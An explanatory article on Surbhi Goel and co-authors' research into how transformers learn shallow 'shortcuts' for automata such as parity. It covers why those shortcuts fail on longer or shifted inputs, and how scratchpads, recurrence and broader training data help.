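# Surbhi Goel on shortcut learning, out-of-distribution failure and generalization

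## What does Surbhi Goel mean by a shortcut?

Surbhi Goel is a computer scientist at the University of Pennsylvania. She works on the theory of machine learning, studying what neural networks can compute, what they learn in practice, and when what they learn holds up. According to Schmidt Sciences' profile *Surbhi Goel*, she earned her doctorate at the University of Texas at Austin, was a postdoctoral researcher at Microsoft Research in New York, and now concentrates on making AI systems trustworthy. Schmidt Sciences, a research funder, made her a fellow in 2025.

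Goel's technical use of the word "shortcut" comes from *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (2022), a paper she wrote with Bingbin Liu, Jordan Ash, Akshay Krishnamurthy and Cyril Zhang, mostly at Microsoft Research. Liu, the first author, was then an intern there. They asked how a network with a handful of layers can carry out a computation that seems to need a hundred sequential steps.

### Layers and steps

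A transformer, the architecture behind today's large language models, processes all positions of a sequence at once. It is a stack of layers, each with two parts. The first, attention, lets each position draw information from across the sequence by taking a weighted average of what the positions hold, with weights that sum to one. In the networks discussed here, a position can draw only on itself and earlier positions. The second part, a small ordinary neural network called a feedforward network, then transforms the result at each position separately. The number of layers is the transformer's depth, and its width is roughly how many numbers a layer handles side by side at each position. Depth limits how much sequential work a transformer can do, because everything inside a layer happens more or less in parallel. Transformers have few layers compared with the length of the text they take in.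 Liu and colleagues mention inputs of thousands of tokens (words or pieces of words) and networks with as few as six layers.

A recurrent network reads a sequence one item at a time and updates a stored state with the same rule at each step, so a thousand items take a thousand steps. This is slow, but it matches how people usually write algorithms.

Both kinds of network learn from examples drawn from a probability distribution called the training distribution. Test inputs from any other distribution are out-of-distribution (OOD). Length generalization means staying correct on one kind of OOD input, sequences longer than any in training.

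To study sequential computation in its barest form, Liu and colleagues use automata. An automaton has a finite set of states Q, a finite set of input symbols Σ and a transition rule δ. It starts in a state q₀ and moves as follows:

qₜ = δ(qₜ₋₁, σₜ)

Here σₜ is the input at step t and qₜ is the state after it. (Strictly, this is a semiautomaton. A full automaton also has a rule for turning states into outputs.)

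The simplest interesting example is parity, which tracks whether the number of 1s so far is odd. The state is 0 for even and 1 for odd. An input of 0 leaves the state alone and an input of 1 switches it. In slides for the paper, Liu and colleagues describe it as a coin lying on a table, where each input is an instruction to turn the coin over or leave it. The task is to report the state after every input. Applied literally, the formula takes T steps for T inputs, because each state depends on the one before it.

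### The definition

A transformer could follow the formula by using one layer for each step. Liu and colleagues use the word shortcut only for solutions that reach the same states with far less depth. They define it for a family of networks, one for each input length T, that give an automaton's correct state at every position for every input of that length. The family is a shortcut if its depth grows as o(T), meaning that depth divided by T shrinks towards zero as T increases.

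This condition alone would allow some uninteresting solutions. A very wide network of fixed depth could memorize the answer for every input sequence, but parity at length 100 has more than 10³⁰ possible sequences. Ten layers could instead memorize ten steps each, but the width would still grow very quickly with sequence length. Goel and her coauthors therefore look for shortcuts whose width grows at most polynomially in T, the number of states and the number of input symbols. Such a network has to use some structure in the automaton.

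A shortcut in this sense is correct on every input of length T, whatever distribution the inputs come from, so the term doesn't imply a defect. But the definition allows a different network for each T. A network that is correct on every input of length 40 may be wrong at length 80, so the definition doesn't guarantee length generalization.

### Parity in three rounds

The first construction works for every finite automaton. It tracks functions instead of states. Each input symbol defines a function from states to states, and for parity there are two, "keep" (K) for an input of 0 and "flip" (F) for an input of 1. Applying two functions in a row is the same as applying a single function. A flip followed by a flip is a keep, and a flip followed by a keep is a flip. The grouping of functions in a long chain doesn't change the result, so a network can combine them in pairs, then combine those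 results in pairs, and so on.

With eight inputs, this takes three rounds, one layer each. In the first round, every position combines its function with the one at the position just before it. In the second round, it uses the function from two places back, and in the third, from four places back. A position with nothing that far back keeps its current function (the published proof fills the gap with padding).

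| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Function | F | K | F | F | K | K | F | K |
| After round 1 | F | F | F | K | F | K | F | F |
| After round 2 | F | F | K | F | K | K | K | F |
| After round 3 | F | F | K | F | F | F | K | K |
| State | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

After one round, position 8 holds the combined effect of inputs 7 and 8. After two rounds it covers inputs 5 to 8, and after three it covers all eight. The result there is "keep", so the state is the starting state, 0, which is correct because the sequence contains four 1s. Every other position also has its answer after the third round.

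Each round doubles the number of inputs that a position covers, so T inputs need about log₂ T layers, or ten layers for 1,024 inputs. A transformer layer can run several attention operations, called heads, side by side. One head attends to the current position and a second attends to the position 1, 2 or 4 places back. The feedforward part of the layer then composes the two functions. The required width depends on the number of states and does not grow with T.

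### Parity in one layer

Parity has a much shallower solution, which needs only one layer for any T. Attention spreads its weight evenly over all the inputs so far, so it returns the number of 1s divided by the number of inputs. Adding a dummy position at the start to take up the spare weight makes the divisor the same everywhere. Every position then holds the count of 1s, up to a fixed scale, and the feedforward part turns it into the count modulo 2.

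The feedforward part in the proof works as a lookup table. It has four units for each value it must recognise, and since the count can run from 0 to T, the table grows with the length of the sequence. A periodic function such as a sine inside the network would make the table unnecessary, but standard transformers do not have one.

So this network holds the count, which is not part of the definition of parity. The count has T + 1 possible values, compared with the automaton's two states.

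### Which automata allow fixed depth?

Liu and colleagues proved that parity is one of a large class of automata, the "solvable" ones, that have shortcuts. Their proof uses a 1965 theorem by Kenneth Krohn and John Rhodes, which shows that finite automata can be broken into elementary parts, somewhat as whole numbers can be factored into primes. A solvable automaton breaks into counters that wrap around at some number, as parity does at 2, and memory units that hold the last value written to them. A single transformer layer can imitate either part, using evenly spread attention for a counter, as above, and attention concentrated on the most recent write for a memory unit. The parts form a cascade in which each takes input from those before it, and the cascade's depth depends on the number of states, not on T.

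The shortcut needs a wide network. The theorem's bound contains a term that is doubly exponential in the number of states, so for all but small automata it describes how network size grows with sequence length but doesn't offer a practical way to build one.

A row of five cups that someone keeps rearranging is an example of an automaton outside the class. Its state is the current order of the cups. With four cups the automaton is solvable, because the possible rearrangements break down into stages within which the order of moves makes no difference, and counters can handle each stage. With five cups, the 60 "even" rearrangements (those that an even number of swaps can produce) form a block that does not break down any further, and the order of moves still matters inside it.

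Liu and colleagues showed that no transformer of fixed depth and polynomial width, working at realistic numerical precision, can track five cups over arbitrarily long sequences unless two classes of problems, TC⁰ and NC¹, are the same. TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of fixed depth and polynomial size can solve using gates that take a majority vote over any number of inputs, and it includes everything such a transformer can compute. NC¹ allows the depth to grow logarithmically but restricts each gate to a few inputs. A 1986 result by David Barrington implies that tracking five cups is as hard as any problem in NC¹, so if such a transformer could do it, TC⁰ would contain all of NC¹.

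Liu and colleagues called the relation between the two classes a major open question and noted the conjecture that they differ. Progress on related problems does not obviously help. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow wrote about the proof of an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP in *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), a post on Computational Complexity, and said that even this result supplies no technique for separating the traditional complexity classes. The three-round method still works for five cups, but the conjecture would rule out doing it in a number of layers that never grows.

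### From existence to training

All of this concerns what a transformer can represent, and training might find a different solution or none. Liu and colleagues trained transformers of 1 to 16 layers on 19 automata, using random sequences of 100 inputs. For every automaton, the best of 20 runs got more than 99% of states right on new sequences from the same distribution. These networks have at most 16 layers, far fewer than the 100 inputs, so they do not process the inputs one by one.

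The experiment cannot show which shortcut the networks learned. At length 100 the method of rounds needs only seven layers, so it would fit in the deeper networks, and a difference between solvable and non-solvable automata is unlikely to appear. The scores did not show the expected difference either. With eight layers, the median run reached 99.4% on the even rearrangements of five objects and only 43.6% on the rearrangements of four, the supposedly easier case, though the two tasks used different sets of moves, which makes them harder to compare. The authors do not claim that training rediscovers the constructions in their proofs. But they looked inside networks trained on one task, a walk along a line with a wall at each end, and found attention heads that sum evenly and others that pick out the last wall touched, much as their construction for that task does.

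### The older meaning of the word

"Shortcut" already had an established, less flattering meaning in machine learning. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) used it for decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more demanding conditions. For example, an image classifier that seems to recognise cows fails on a picture of a cow on a beach because it has relied on the grass. Another network detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, and combined that with how common pneumonia was there.

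In a toy example, Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell stars from moons, with the stars always in the top right or bottom left of the picture and the moons in the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures of the same kind. When the shapes moved to other corners, its accuracy fell to chance, because it had learned location. It could also have classified the training data by shape, or by counting white pixels, since the moons were smaller. No test on data from the training distribution can distinguish these rules. They accordingly place shortcuts between overfitted rules, which fail even on new data from the same distribution, and the intended rule, which still works when the distribution changes. The people who set the task decide which rule is the intended one.

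This sense concerns how a network's behaviour compares with what somebody intended, while the sense in the automata paper concerns the number of layers. A network can be a shortcut in one sense but not the other. For example, the three-round parity network has no statistical fault, and the star-and-moon network has no long computation to compress.

### Where the two meanings meet

Liu and colleagues address the double meaning of "shortcut" and propose that "partially-learned computational shortcuts can be statistical shortcuts". They also included "shortcut learning" in the paper's keywords at the ICLR conference.

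The one-layer parity network's lookup table needs a correct entry for every possible count of 1s, but training can fill in only the entries that the training data use. Suppose that each training sequence is 100 fair coin tosses, with heads recorded as 1. Only about one sequence in a thousand contains more than 65 heads, so the entries from 66 to 100 get almost no practice. A network with those entries wrong still scores nearly perfectly on sequences like the ones in training, but it fails on sequences with many more 1s. Such a network has learned a shortcut in the sense of Geirhos and colleagues, and it is also an incomplete version of a construction that would have been exact. A recurrent network that tracks the state itself has only two values to learn, and both appear constantly in training. On this account, the shallow solution is vulnerable because it relies on a count that isn't part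 of the task, and so depends on how well the training data cover that count.

In the abstract of *Thinking fast with Transformers*, a seminar at Penn in April 2023, Goel (2023) uses "shortcut" for both the solution that replicates an automaton exactly and the brittle one that comes out of training. The abstract begins with the exact shallow solutions, reports that ordinary training finds them, and closes by "highlighting the brittleness" of shortcuts in out-of-distribution scenarios. In an earlier lecture at the Simons Institute in Berkeley, *What Functions Do Transformers Prefer to Represent?*, Goel (2022) presented the result mainly as one about capacity. Because attention can compute averages and pick out a few inputs among many, a transformer can replicate T steps of an automaton with o(T) depth. Goel credits her four co-authors in the 2023 abstract, and Liu's lecture of the same title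 uses the same o(T) definition.

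## Why do shortcuts fail on longer or different inputs?

If a trained parity network counts the 1s and looks up the answer, it should make mistakes on counts that were rare in training. Liu and colleagues tested this in their 2022 paper. Their main experiment had shown little sign of this problem, with the best runs passing 99% accuracy on every automaton. Memorization can't explain that accuracy, because the networks trained on at most a million sequences (up to five million for some tasks, according to an appendix), a tiny fraction of the possible ones.

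However, the score is the percentage of individual positions a network gets right, so a network at 99% could still make a mistake in every sequence of length 100. Typical runs also did worse than the best one. With eight layers, the best parity run reached 99.7% and the median run 84.9%.

### Changing the share of 1s

Liu and colleagues trained transformers to compute the parity of 40-bit sequences in which 0 and 1 were equally likely. They compared the transformers with an LSTM (long short-term memory), a recurrent network with learned gates that control what it stores and discards. For the out-of-distribution tests, they kept the length at 40 and varied the probability of a 1 from 5% to 95%. The transformers' accuracy fell sharply as the probability moved away from one half, while the LSTM made no errors at any setting.

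Such a shift can take a counting network well outside its training data, as some arithmetic that is not in the paper shows. The number of 1s in 100 fair bits has a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 5, so a million sequences will rarely include one with more than about 74. If 90% of the bits are 1s, the mean is 90, and almost every sequence ends on a count that was absent from training. At length 40, as in the experiment, a million fair sequences will rarely include a count above 35, and the mean with 90% ones is 36. A smaller shift, to 70% ones, gives a mean of 28, which about one in 120 training sequences reaches.

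A lookup table fitted only to the counts in training has no learned answer for other counts, whereas a network that had learned the rule "odd and even alternate" could handle any count.

Liu and colleagues then tested the counting explanation more directly by sorting test sequences by their number of 1s. Accuracy fell as this number moved away from the one expected in training, as the explanation predicts. But it fell further for low counts than for high ones, even though every training sequence passes through the low counts. They suggest that the networks learned to associate counts with positions. In training, a count of 5 usually occurs near the start of a sequence, but in a test sequence with few 1s it can occur near the end. When they randomly shifted the positions during training, accuracy at low counts improved significantly.

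So the networks probably relied on combinations of count and position, which are harder for training data to cover than counts alone. This evidence comes from the networks' behaviour, as nobody located a counter inside the parity networks.

### Longer sequences

The length tests also used networks trained on sequences of 40 inputs, and ran them on sequences of 8 to 128. The tasks were parity and tracking open brackets, with two kinds of bracket nested at most four deep. On both tasks, the transformers' accuracy dropped sharply beyond length 40, while the LSTM's stayed perfect.

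Unfamiliar positions are an obvious possible cause of failure on longer inputs. A transformer learns the order of its inputs from position encodings, numbers that mark each input's place, and a network trained on 40 positions has had no training on the encoding for position 90. Liu and colleagues removed this difficulty by adding a random offset of up to 400 to the positions in each training batch. Accuracy on long sequences rose a great deal but remained imperfect. Training without position encodings also improved accuracy but did not make it perfect.

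For parity, the counting explanation accounts for the remaining failure. A sequence of 128 fair bits contains 64 ones on average, but a sequence of 40 bits can contain at most 40, so longer sequences can have unfamiliar counts of ones even when their positions are familiar. The sorting by count covered only parity, and the failure on brackets has no equally specific explanation.

### A task with nothing to count

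Solvable automata contain memory units as well as counters. Attention looks ideal for the memory units, since a network only has to put all its attention weight on the most recent write. In *Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2023), Goel and her four co-authors on the automata paper tested whether transformers learn to do this reliably. A flip-flop is an electronic circuit that stores one bit.

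A flip-flop string pairs each instruction with a bit. "Write" stores its bit, "ignore" has a random bit with no effect, and after "read" the network has to supply the stored bit. After "write 0, ignore 1, ignore 0, read", for example, the answer is 0. Each string had 256 instruction-bit pairs (512 tokens), starting with a write and ending with a read. Liu and colleagues proved that a transformer with two layers and one attention head per layer can do this task without error.

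They trained on strings with 80% ignore instructions and tested on two other mixtures. The last two rows of the table follow from the first two and are not in the paper.

| | Training | Sparse test | Dense test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore instructions | 80% | 98% | 10% |
| Writes and reads | 10% each | 1% each | 45% each |
| Average writes per string | 26 | 3.5 | 115 |
| Chance of no write in 100 instructions | 0.003% | 37% | practically zero |

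Any string in the two tests could also have appeared in training, but some kinds were extremely unlikely to appear. The standard training run used 160,000 strings containing about 4.2 million reads in total. By the same arithmetic, only about 70 of those reads came after 100 or more instructions without a write.

The baseline transformer had six layers and 19 million parameters, and Liu and colleagues trained it 500 times with different random starts and data. It made no errors on new strings from the training distribution. On the sparse and dense strings, most of its answers were still right, but it made sporadic errors on both, which they called attention glitches. Error rates varied widely between runs, and even at different points in the same run. A one-layer LSTM with 133,000 parameters, trained on 20 times less data, made no errors in any of 100 runs.

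Forgetting over long distances would explain the sparse errors but not the dense ones, because in a dense string the relevant write is usually no more than three instructions back.

The same study tested existing language models, the largest with 20 billion parameters, on an English version of the task. In the text, Alice turned a light on or off, Bob ate apples and bananas, and the model had to complete "The light is turned". Larger models did best, but all of them got worse as the text grew longer. This evidence is weaker because the models had to work out the task from an example, which is another possible source of error.

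### Two ways for attention to miss

Liu and colleagues proposed two causes. The first is that attention is too diffuse. To divide its weight, an attention head gives every available position a score, raises *e* to the power of each score, and divides by the total. In a network with fixed weights the scores have limits, say −s and s. Among T positions, the largest share that any single one can receive is then

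e²ˢ / (e²ˢ + T − 1)

With s = 4, for example, the limit is 97% for 100 positions, 85% for 512 and 37% for 5,000. The rest of the weight goes to other positions.

Attention that leaks to ignored positions need not cause errors, because the network can learn to disregard their contents. Leaks to older writes are more dangerous, since those writes may hold the opposite bit. Liu and colleagues therefore connect dilution mainly with the dense strings, which contain over four times as many writes as the training strings.

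Hard attention, which puts all the weight on one position, would stop attention from leaking to other positions, but it can settle on the wrong one. They analysed a one-layer network in which the position encoding is the position number divided by a constant. The score that position i gives to position j includes a term proportional to i × j, which can outweigh the rest of the score on a long enough input. If the term's coefficient is positive, attention goes to the latest position even when nothing was written there. If it is negative, attention can go to an early write instead of a more recent one. Only a coefficient of exactly zero works at every length, but a small error may do no harm at the training lengths.

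They found this kind of drift in a one-layer network trained on sequences of 500 inputs. They tested it on a sequence of 834 inputs, with the last write at position 34. The network attended correctly to that write at first, but its attention later moved away, and by the end it attended only to recent inputs that held no stored value.

Liu and colleagues call this analysis preliminary. The second proof covers a single layer with one head, but the baseline had six layers of eight heads each. Faults in several layers or heads could combine. The researchers did not establish how many of the baseline's errors came from either cause.

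### Later tests by other groups

Both studies used small transformers trained from scratch on artificial tasks, and both are now several years old. Other groups have since found the same weakness at longer lengths. In *The Lagrangian Brain* (2026), transformers had to track parity, sums modulo 5 and rearrangements of three objects. Beyond the training length, they got at most three strings in a thousand completely right, while an LSTM stayed exact. On rearrangements of five objects, the LSTM's accuracy fell from 99.9% of strings at length 40 to 85.8% at length 1,000, so the perfect scores of LSTMs in the earlier studies don't carry over to every automaton.

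*On Locality and Length Generalization in Visual Reasoning* (2026) reports a similar contrast for parity presented in pictures. Networks that strictly updated a state step by step performed better on longer tasks than networks with attention. But a recurrent network could also learn a shortcut if it saw the whole picture at full resolution instead of a small part at a time.

These results show that the failure recurs, but they provide little evidence about what the transformers learned. Ebrahimi, Defferrard and colleagues (2026), in *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models*, investigated this question with more than 200,000 training runs, mostly on sums modulo some number, with parity as the simplest case. They measured how much data each kind of network needed and whether training at one length helped at another. For transformers it helped very little or even hurt, which suggests that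 they learned a separate solution for each length. Recurrent networks reused what they had learned. The more a network shared between lengths, the better it performed on sequences longer than any in training.

This fits the formal definition of a shortcut, which allows a different network for every length. It also means the weakness hurts performance when the test data match the training data. When Ebrahimi and colleagues supplied only the final answer, with no intermediate sums, the transformers failed on all but the smallest versions of the task, while recurrent networks learned larger versions from far fewer examples.

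A shortcut may also interfere with later learning. In *Shortcut Solutions Learned by Transformers Impair Continual Compositional Reasoning*, Redman, Johnson and Robinson (2026) compared BERT, a transformer, with ALBERT, a version that uses the same weights in every layer and so works more like a loop. They trained both on chains of four variables, each defined in terms of the one before, and shuffled the definitions. Both models reached 100% on four variables. BERT performed at chance on a fifth and sixth variable, while ALBERT generalized to them. ALBERT then learned two further tasks of the same structure more quickly. BERT benefited less, and one of its four runs failed to learn the new tasks at all.

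In small versions of the two networks, ALBERT's attention went mainly from each definition to the preceding one, as a step-by-step method requires. Attention in BERT's later layers concentrated on a single token in the first definition, which Redman and colleagues interpret as a sign of a shortcut. They didn't test whether these patterns caused the difference. The shortcut also doesn't explain every failure, because both networks almost completely forgot each old task while learning the next.

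Evidence is mixed on implicit reasoning, in which a model works out an answer without writing down the steps. In *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts*, Lin, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained a 12-layer transformer on chains of up to five additions and subtractions. When the steps always appeared in the order of calculation, the model solved all the problems of the lengths it was trained on, 99% of those with six steps and nearly 90% of those with seven. The researchers replaced values inside the network to see how its answer changed, and found that it calculated each intermediate result and passed it to the next step.

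So a transformer can learn a step-by-step method that extends somewhat beyond its training. But this network had 12 layers, enough to do seven steps in a row without compressing the calculation. The automata networks had at most 16 layers for 100 steps, too few for one layer per step.

When Lin and colleagues shuffled the order of the steps, accuracy on five-step problems fell to about 40%. The network seemed to string the numbers together without working out the variables. This works for a = 6 + 2, b = a − 3, c = 4 + b, where c is 6 + 2 − 3 + 4, but it fails if the second step is b = 3 − a, because the signs of 6 and 2 then have to change. On five-step problems in forward order, the network got 92% right when no step subtracted a variable, 20% when one did and 4% when two did. About a quarter of the steps in the training data subtracted a variable, so the network was failing on familiar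 inputs and had never fully learned the task it was trained on.

The same pattern appeared in four large language models from 2024. GPT-4o's accuracy on three-step problems fell from nearly 100% to about 30% when two of the steps subtracted a variable. Much stronger models have replaced all four, and the test covered only answers that the models gave without writing out their steps.

*Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen* (Gray, 2026) disputes the broader claim that transformers can only interpolate between examples like those in their training data. Gray trained a two-layer transformer to predict the next state of a row of cells, each 0 or 1. A cell's next value is the parity of its current value and those of its two neighbours. These three cells have eight possible patterns, and Gray withheld the correct answer for one of them throughout training. Changing any one bit reverses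 the parity, so the patterns most similar to the withheld one all have the opposite answer. Gray proved that several standard methods that predict from similar examples must fail on this task.

The transformer could recover the missing answer with up to 100% accuracy, but it did so in only 8 of 80 runs with short training. With longer training on the patterns that had failed at first, it succeeded in 47 of 60 runs. To succeed, it also had to predict several steps ahead, so that a wrong answer for the missing pattern would cause errors in later cells whose correct values it did receive. On a related rule, none of ten runs succeeded when the network predicted only one step.

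The training data therefore contained indirect evidence of the withheld answer. A parity network trained on 40 bits has no such evidence about how to handle a count of 60, because nothing in its training depends on that count. Gray accepts that transformers fail on longer sequences but attributes this to position encodings and the structure of sequences, not to an inability to compute. The random offsets in the 2022 experiments support part of that view, since they showed that unfamiliar positions caused much of the failure. However, the transformers still made errors after training had covered every position in the test.

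## Do scratchpads, recurrence or broader data fix the problem?

Goel and her co-authors tried two ways to repair a parity network that counts the 1s and looks up the answer. The first makes the network track the state step by step, using either a scratchpad or a recurrent architecture. The second keeps the shallow solution and trains it on data that cover more of the inputs it will receive.

### Scratchpads

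A scratchpad lets a transformer write down each state and read it back before computing the next one. Without one, the network receives only the inputs and outputs all the states at once. Liu and colleagues built the scratchpad version by alternating inputs with states: σ₁, q₁, σ₂, q₂ and so on. The network predicts a state after each input, and training ignores its predictions after states. For the parity of 1, 0, 1, 1, the full sequence is 1, **1**, 0, **1**, 1, **0**, 1, **1**, with the states in bold.

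During training, the correct states are already in the sequence. At test time, the network predicts them one by one, and each prediction becomes part of the input for the next. Predicting the states in this way splits one long computation into T small ones that each need only the latest state and the latest input. For parity, there are only four combinations of state and input, and all of them are common in training.

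However, the earlier inputs are still there, so the network can ignore the written states and learn the same parallel shortcut. The scratchpad alone did not improve performance on longer sequences. Liu and colleagues therefore added a recency bias, which steers attention towards nearby positions. This is a softer version of limiting attention to the latest input and the latest state, in which case the network would have to apply the update rule.

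Transformers trained with both a scratchpad and a recency bias kept perfect accuracy on the tests that ordinary transformers had failed, both with altered shares of 1s and on longer sequences. Liu and colleagues did not expect a recency bias to help without a scratchpad, because parity depends on the oldest input as much as on the newest.

A scratchpad slows the network down because it has to run once for every state. As the paper acknowledges, this gives up the whole computational advantage of a shallow shortcut. Training can still handle all positions at once, since the correct states are known in advance. A scratchpad may also leave some attention glitches in place. In the flip-flop study, Liu and colleagues pointed out that a single written step may contain a memory lookup, which the network has to perform internally.

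### What the written steps save

*A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* (Joshi, Vardi and colleagues, 2025), which Goel wrote with six others, gives a theoretical account of why written steps make learning easier. It considers an unknown rule that takes a string of tokens and produces the next one. Applying the rule T times gives a chain of thought, and the last token is the answer. Because the rule is the same at every step, the learner has only one rule to learn, however long the chain. The learner sees either complete chains or only questions and answers.

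The number of examples needed depends on the set of rules that the learner has to consider. A standard measure of how flexible such a set is, the VC dimension D, is the largest number of inputs that its rules can label in every possible combination. For binary tokens and a fixed target accuracy, the upper bounds grow as follows:

- with answers only, in proportion to D × T
- with complete chains, in proportion to D × log T

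The first bound cannot be improved in general. For any D and T, Joshi and colleagues constructed a set of rules for which any learner given fewer than DT/2 examples, with answers only, will have an error rate of at least 25% with a probability of at least 80%. For D = 10 and T = 1,000, DT/2 is 5,000 examples. The bound for complete chains depends on D × log₂ T, which is only about 100 here, although that bound also includes constants.

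A learner that sees the complete chain can check a candidate rule at each of its T steps. With answers only, it has to allow for every way the hidden steps could have gone, and there can be about 2ᵀ of them. The bounds depend on the logarithm of the number of cases, so the bound for complete chains contains log T and the bound for answers only contains T.

Written steps do not always reduce the number of examples a learner needs. If the set of possible rules is finite, that number has a bound that grows with the logarithm of the set's size and doesn't depend on T, with or without the steps. But the steps can still greatly reduce the computation needed. Joshi and colleagues studied rules that compare a weighted sum of the last d bits with a threshold. When the training data includes every step, a learner can find a suitable rule efficiently by linear programming. When it includes only the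 answers, no learner can do so in polynomial time if TC⁰ circuits are hard to learn. Standard cryptographic assumptions, such as the difficulty of breaking RSA encryption, imply that they are.

These theorems assume that training and test questions come from the same distribution and that T is fixed. They help explain why a step-by-step rule is easier to learn, but they don't guarantee that it will work on longer problems. *Optimal Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Learning via Bagging* (2026) uses the same framework with a stricter test, in which any wrong token in the chain counts as a failure.

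### Written reasoning on longer problems

Later experiments show that written reasoning can itself be brittle. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, trained language models from scratch to transform strings of letters. One operation moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet, so that APPLE becomes NCCYR, and the other rotates the string by one position. Models trained on strings of four letters failed on strings of three or five, sometimes adding or dropping letters to match the length used in training. Models trained on only one number of steps failed on other numbers of steps. When a model was trained on three of the four ordered pairs of operations, its written steps for the fourth were always right, but its final answer was right only 0.01% of the time.

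*Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for some of these failures. Zhiyuan Li and Nathan Srebro, who worked on the theory with Goel, also contributed to this paper. The team trained six-layer transformers to evaluate nested expressions modulo 10, such as add(square(double(2)), 1), which equals 7. One version wrote all its work in a single growing text. The other, a recursive model, opened a fresh context for each subproblem and passed back only the answer. Both trained on the same calculations, each of which took at most 595 tokens to write out in full.

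| Length of the full written calculation, relative to the training limit | Single growing text | Separate contexts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 1 times | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| 1 to 1.25 times | 79.0% | 99.3% |
| 1.25 to 1.5 times | 24.5% | 99.3% |
| 1.5 to 2 times | 14.2% | 99.6% |
| 3 to 5 times | 10.1% | 92.4% |
| More than 5 times | 9.7% | 76.4% |

With ten possible answers, 10% is about what guessing would achieve. Yang and colleagues proved that a transformer reading the whole text can imitate the recursive model with little extra size, so capacity does not explain the gap. They attribute it to new shortcuts in the growing text. For example, if the result of an inner calculation often equals the final answer in training, a network can learn to copy that result. Separate contexts hide such cues. The recency bias of 2022 had a similar but milder effect, because it made it harder for the network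 to use anything except the latest state and input.

In *Boule or Baguette?*, Tong, Çakar and Pehlevan (2026) found that written reasoning helped with longer problems in some tests. They fine-tuned existing language models to judge whether statements in propositional logic are true, training some to write a proof first and others to answer directly. They trained all the models on statements with proofs up to the median length and tested them on statements with longer proofs. On varied statements with fairly short proofs, the models that wrote proofs usually did better, especially the larger ones. On narrow families of statements that need long proofs, they did worse, by as much as 50 percentage points for a model with 7 billion parameters.

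The proof-writing models made fewer ordinary mistakes about truth and falsity, but they often failed to finish the deep problems. Errors can also build up along a chain. If each step had an independent 99.9% chance of being right, a 1,000-step chain would be entirely right only 37% of the time. Tong and colleagues caution that their models learned from supplied proofs, so the results may not carry over to systems that learn to write their own reasoning through reinforcement learning.

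### Recurrence

A recurrent network is built to process a sequence step by step, so it doesn't need to count the 1s to compute parity. Training can still produce a poor update rule, but a longer sequence only requires applying the same rule more times.

The LSTM also handled missing information better. Liu and colleagues hid some of the correct states during training on sequences of 100 inputs. On rearrangements of five objects, the transformers became less accurate when more states were hidden, while the LSTM did not. On parity, both stayed accurate.

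Recurrence again loses parallel speed, this time in training as well as use. A recurrent network must take its steps one after another, while a shortcut handles all positions together in a few layers. Liu and colleagues describe this as a trade-off in which neither architecture is better in every way, and they left finding a practical design with both advantages to future work.

Recurrent networks may also fail at extremely long dependencies, according to a footnote in the flip-flop study. The study's perfect LSTM scores come from strings of only 256 instructions. In the 2026 tests described earlier, the LSTM lost accuracy on five-object rearrangements at length 1,000, which gives some support to this caution.

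A more basic limit is memory. Malach, Saremi and colleagues (2025) studied state space models, a newer family of recurrent designs that includes Mamba, in *To Infinity and Beyond*. These models have a fixed-size memory, and b bits of memory can distinguish at most 2ᵇ situations. When n is large enough, the sum of two n-digit numbers has more possible values than that. They proved that such a model must then fail on a substantial share of problems. Writing out more reasoning doesn't help, because the model has to read it back into the same memory. The theorem is consistent with the LSTM's success on parity, which needs only one bit of state however long the input is.

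The models did much better when they could read and write an external memory as often as they needed. Mamba trained with this tool on additions of up to five digits and could then add numbers of 1,000 digits. The gains were more modest on the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. Malach and colleagues also proved that suitable training data exist for any tractable task of this kind. The data have to show the model how to use the tool on that task, so the method combines recurrence with something like a scratchpad and carefully designed examples.

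### Broader data

In the flip-flop study, Liu and colleagues tested the most direct way to improve coverage. They trained the baseline transformer on an equal mixture of strings with 10%, 90% and 98% ignore instructions, instead of strings with 80%. By the same arithmetic as before, 160,000 strings from the mixture contain about 50,000 hard cases, meaning reads that follow at least 100 instructions without a write, compared with about 70 in the original training data.

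Errors fell sharply on all three kinds of string, and the researchers detected none in 6 of 25 runs. In their results section, they write that this approach works "near-perfectly", but in the conclusion they write that only recurrence and training on such data "work perfectly". "Near-perfectly" is more accurate, since the other 19 runs each made at least one error, while the LSTM made none in 100 runs. Even a network with no detected errors may be imperfect. If the roughly 300,000 test predictions in a run were independent, finding no errors would rule out only error rates above about one in 100,000, at 95% confidence.

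More of the original data, longer training and larger networks also helped, but the improvements were orders of magnitude smaller. Some of these changes reduced errors on sparse strings but increased them on dense ones, or the reverse.

Liu and colleagues then tried to make the network more robust without changing the data. Across the study, they trained 10,625 transformers, with at least 25 runs for each setting. Among other things, they varied the position encodings and the amount of dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. They also tried attention sharpening, which penalizes an attention head for spreading its weight over many positions. Sharpening cut errors about tenfold, but no setting eliminated them. Heavy dropout and sharpening helped most on sparse strings and fixed position encodings on dense ones, and the team struggled to find a setting that reliably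 improved both.

Sharpened attention can still focus on the wrong position. In one small network, an attention head concentrated on an early write when it should have used a later one.

Adding harder examples can also backfire. In *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained transformers to decide which points in a graph are connected by a path of links. In the method they analysed, each layer triples the distance the transformer can search, much as each round of the parity method doubles it. They proved that a simplified transformer with L layers can solve every graph in which connected points are at most 3ᴸ links apart, but that it cannot solve every graph with distances of 3ᴸ + 1 if its weights are nonnegative.

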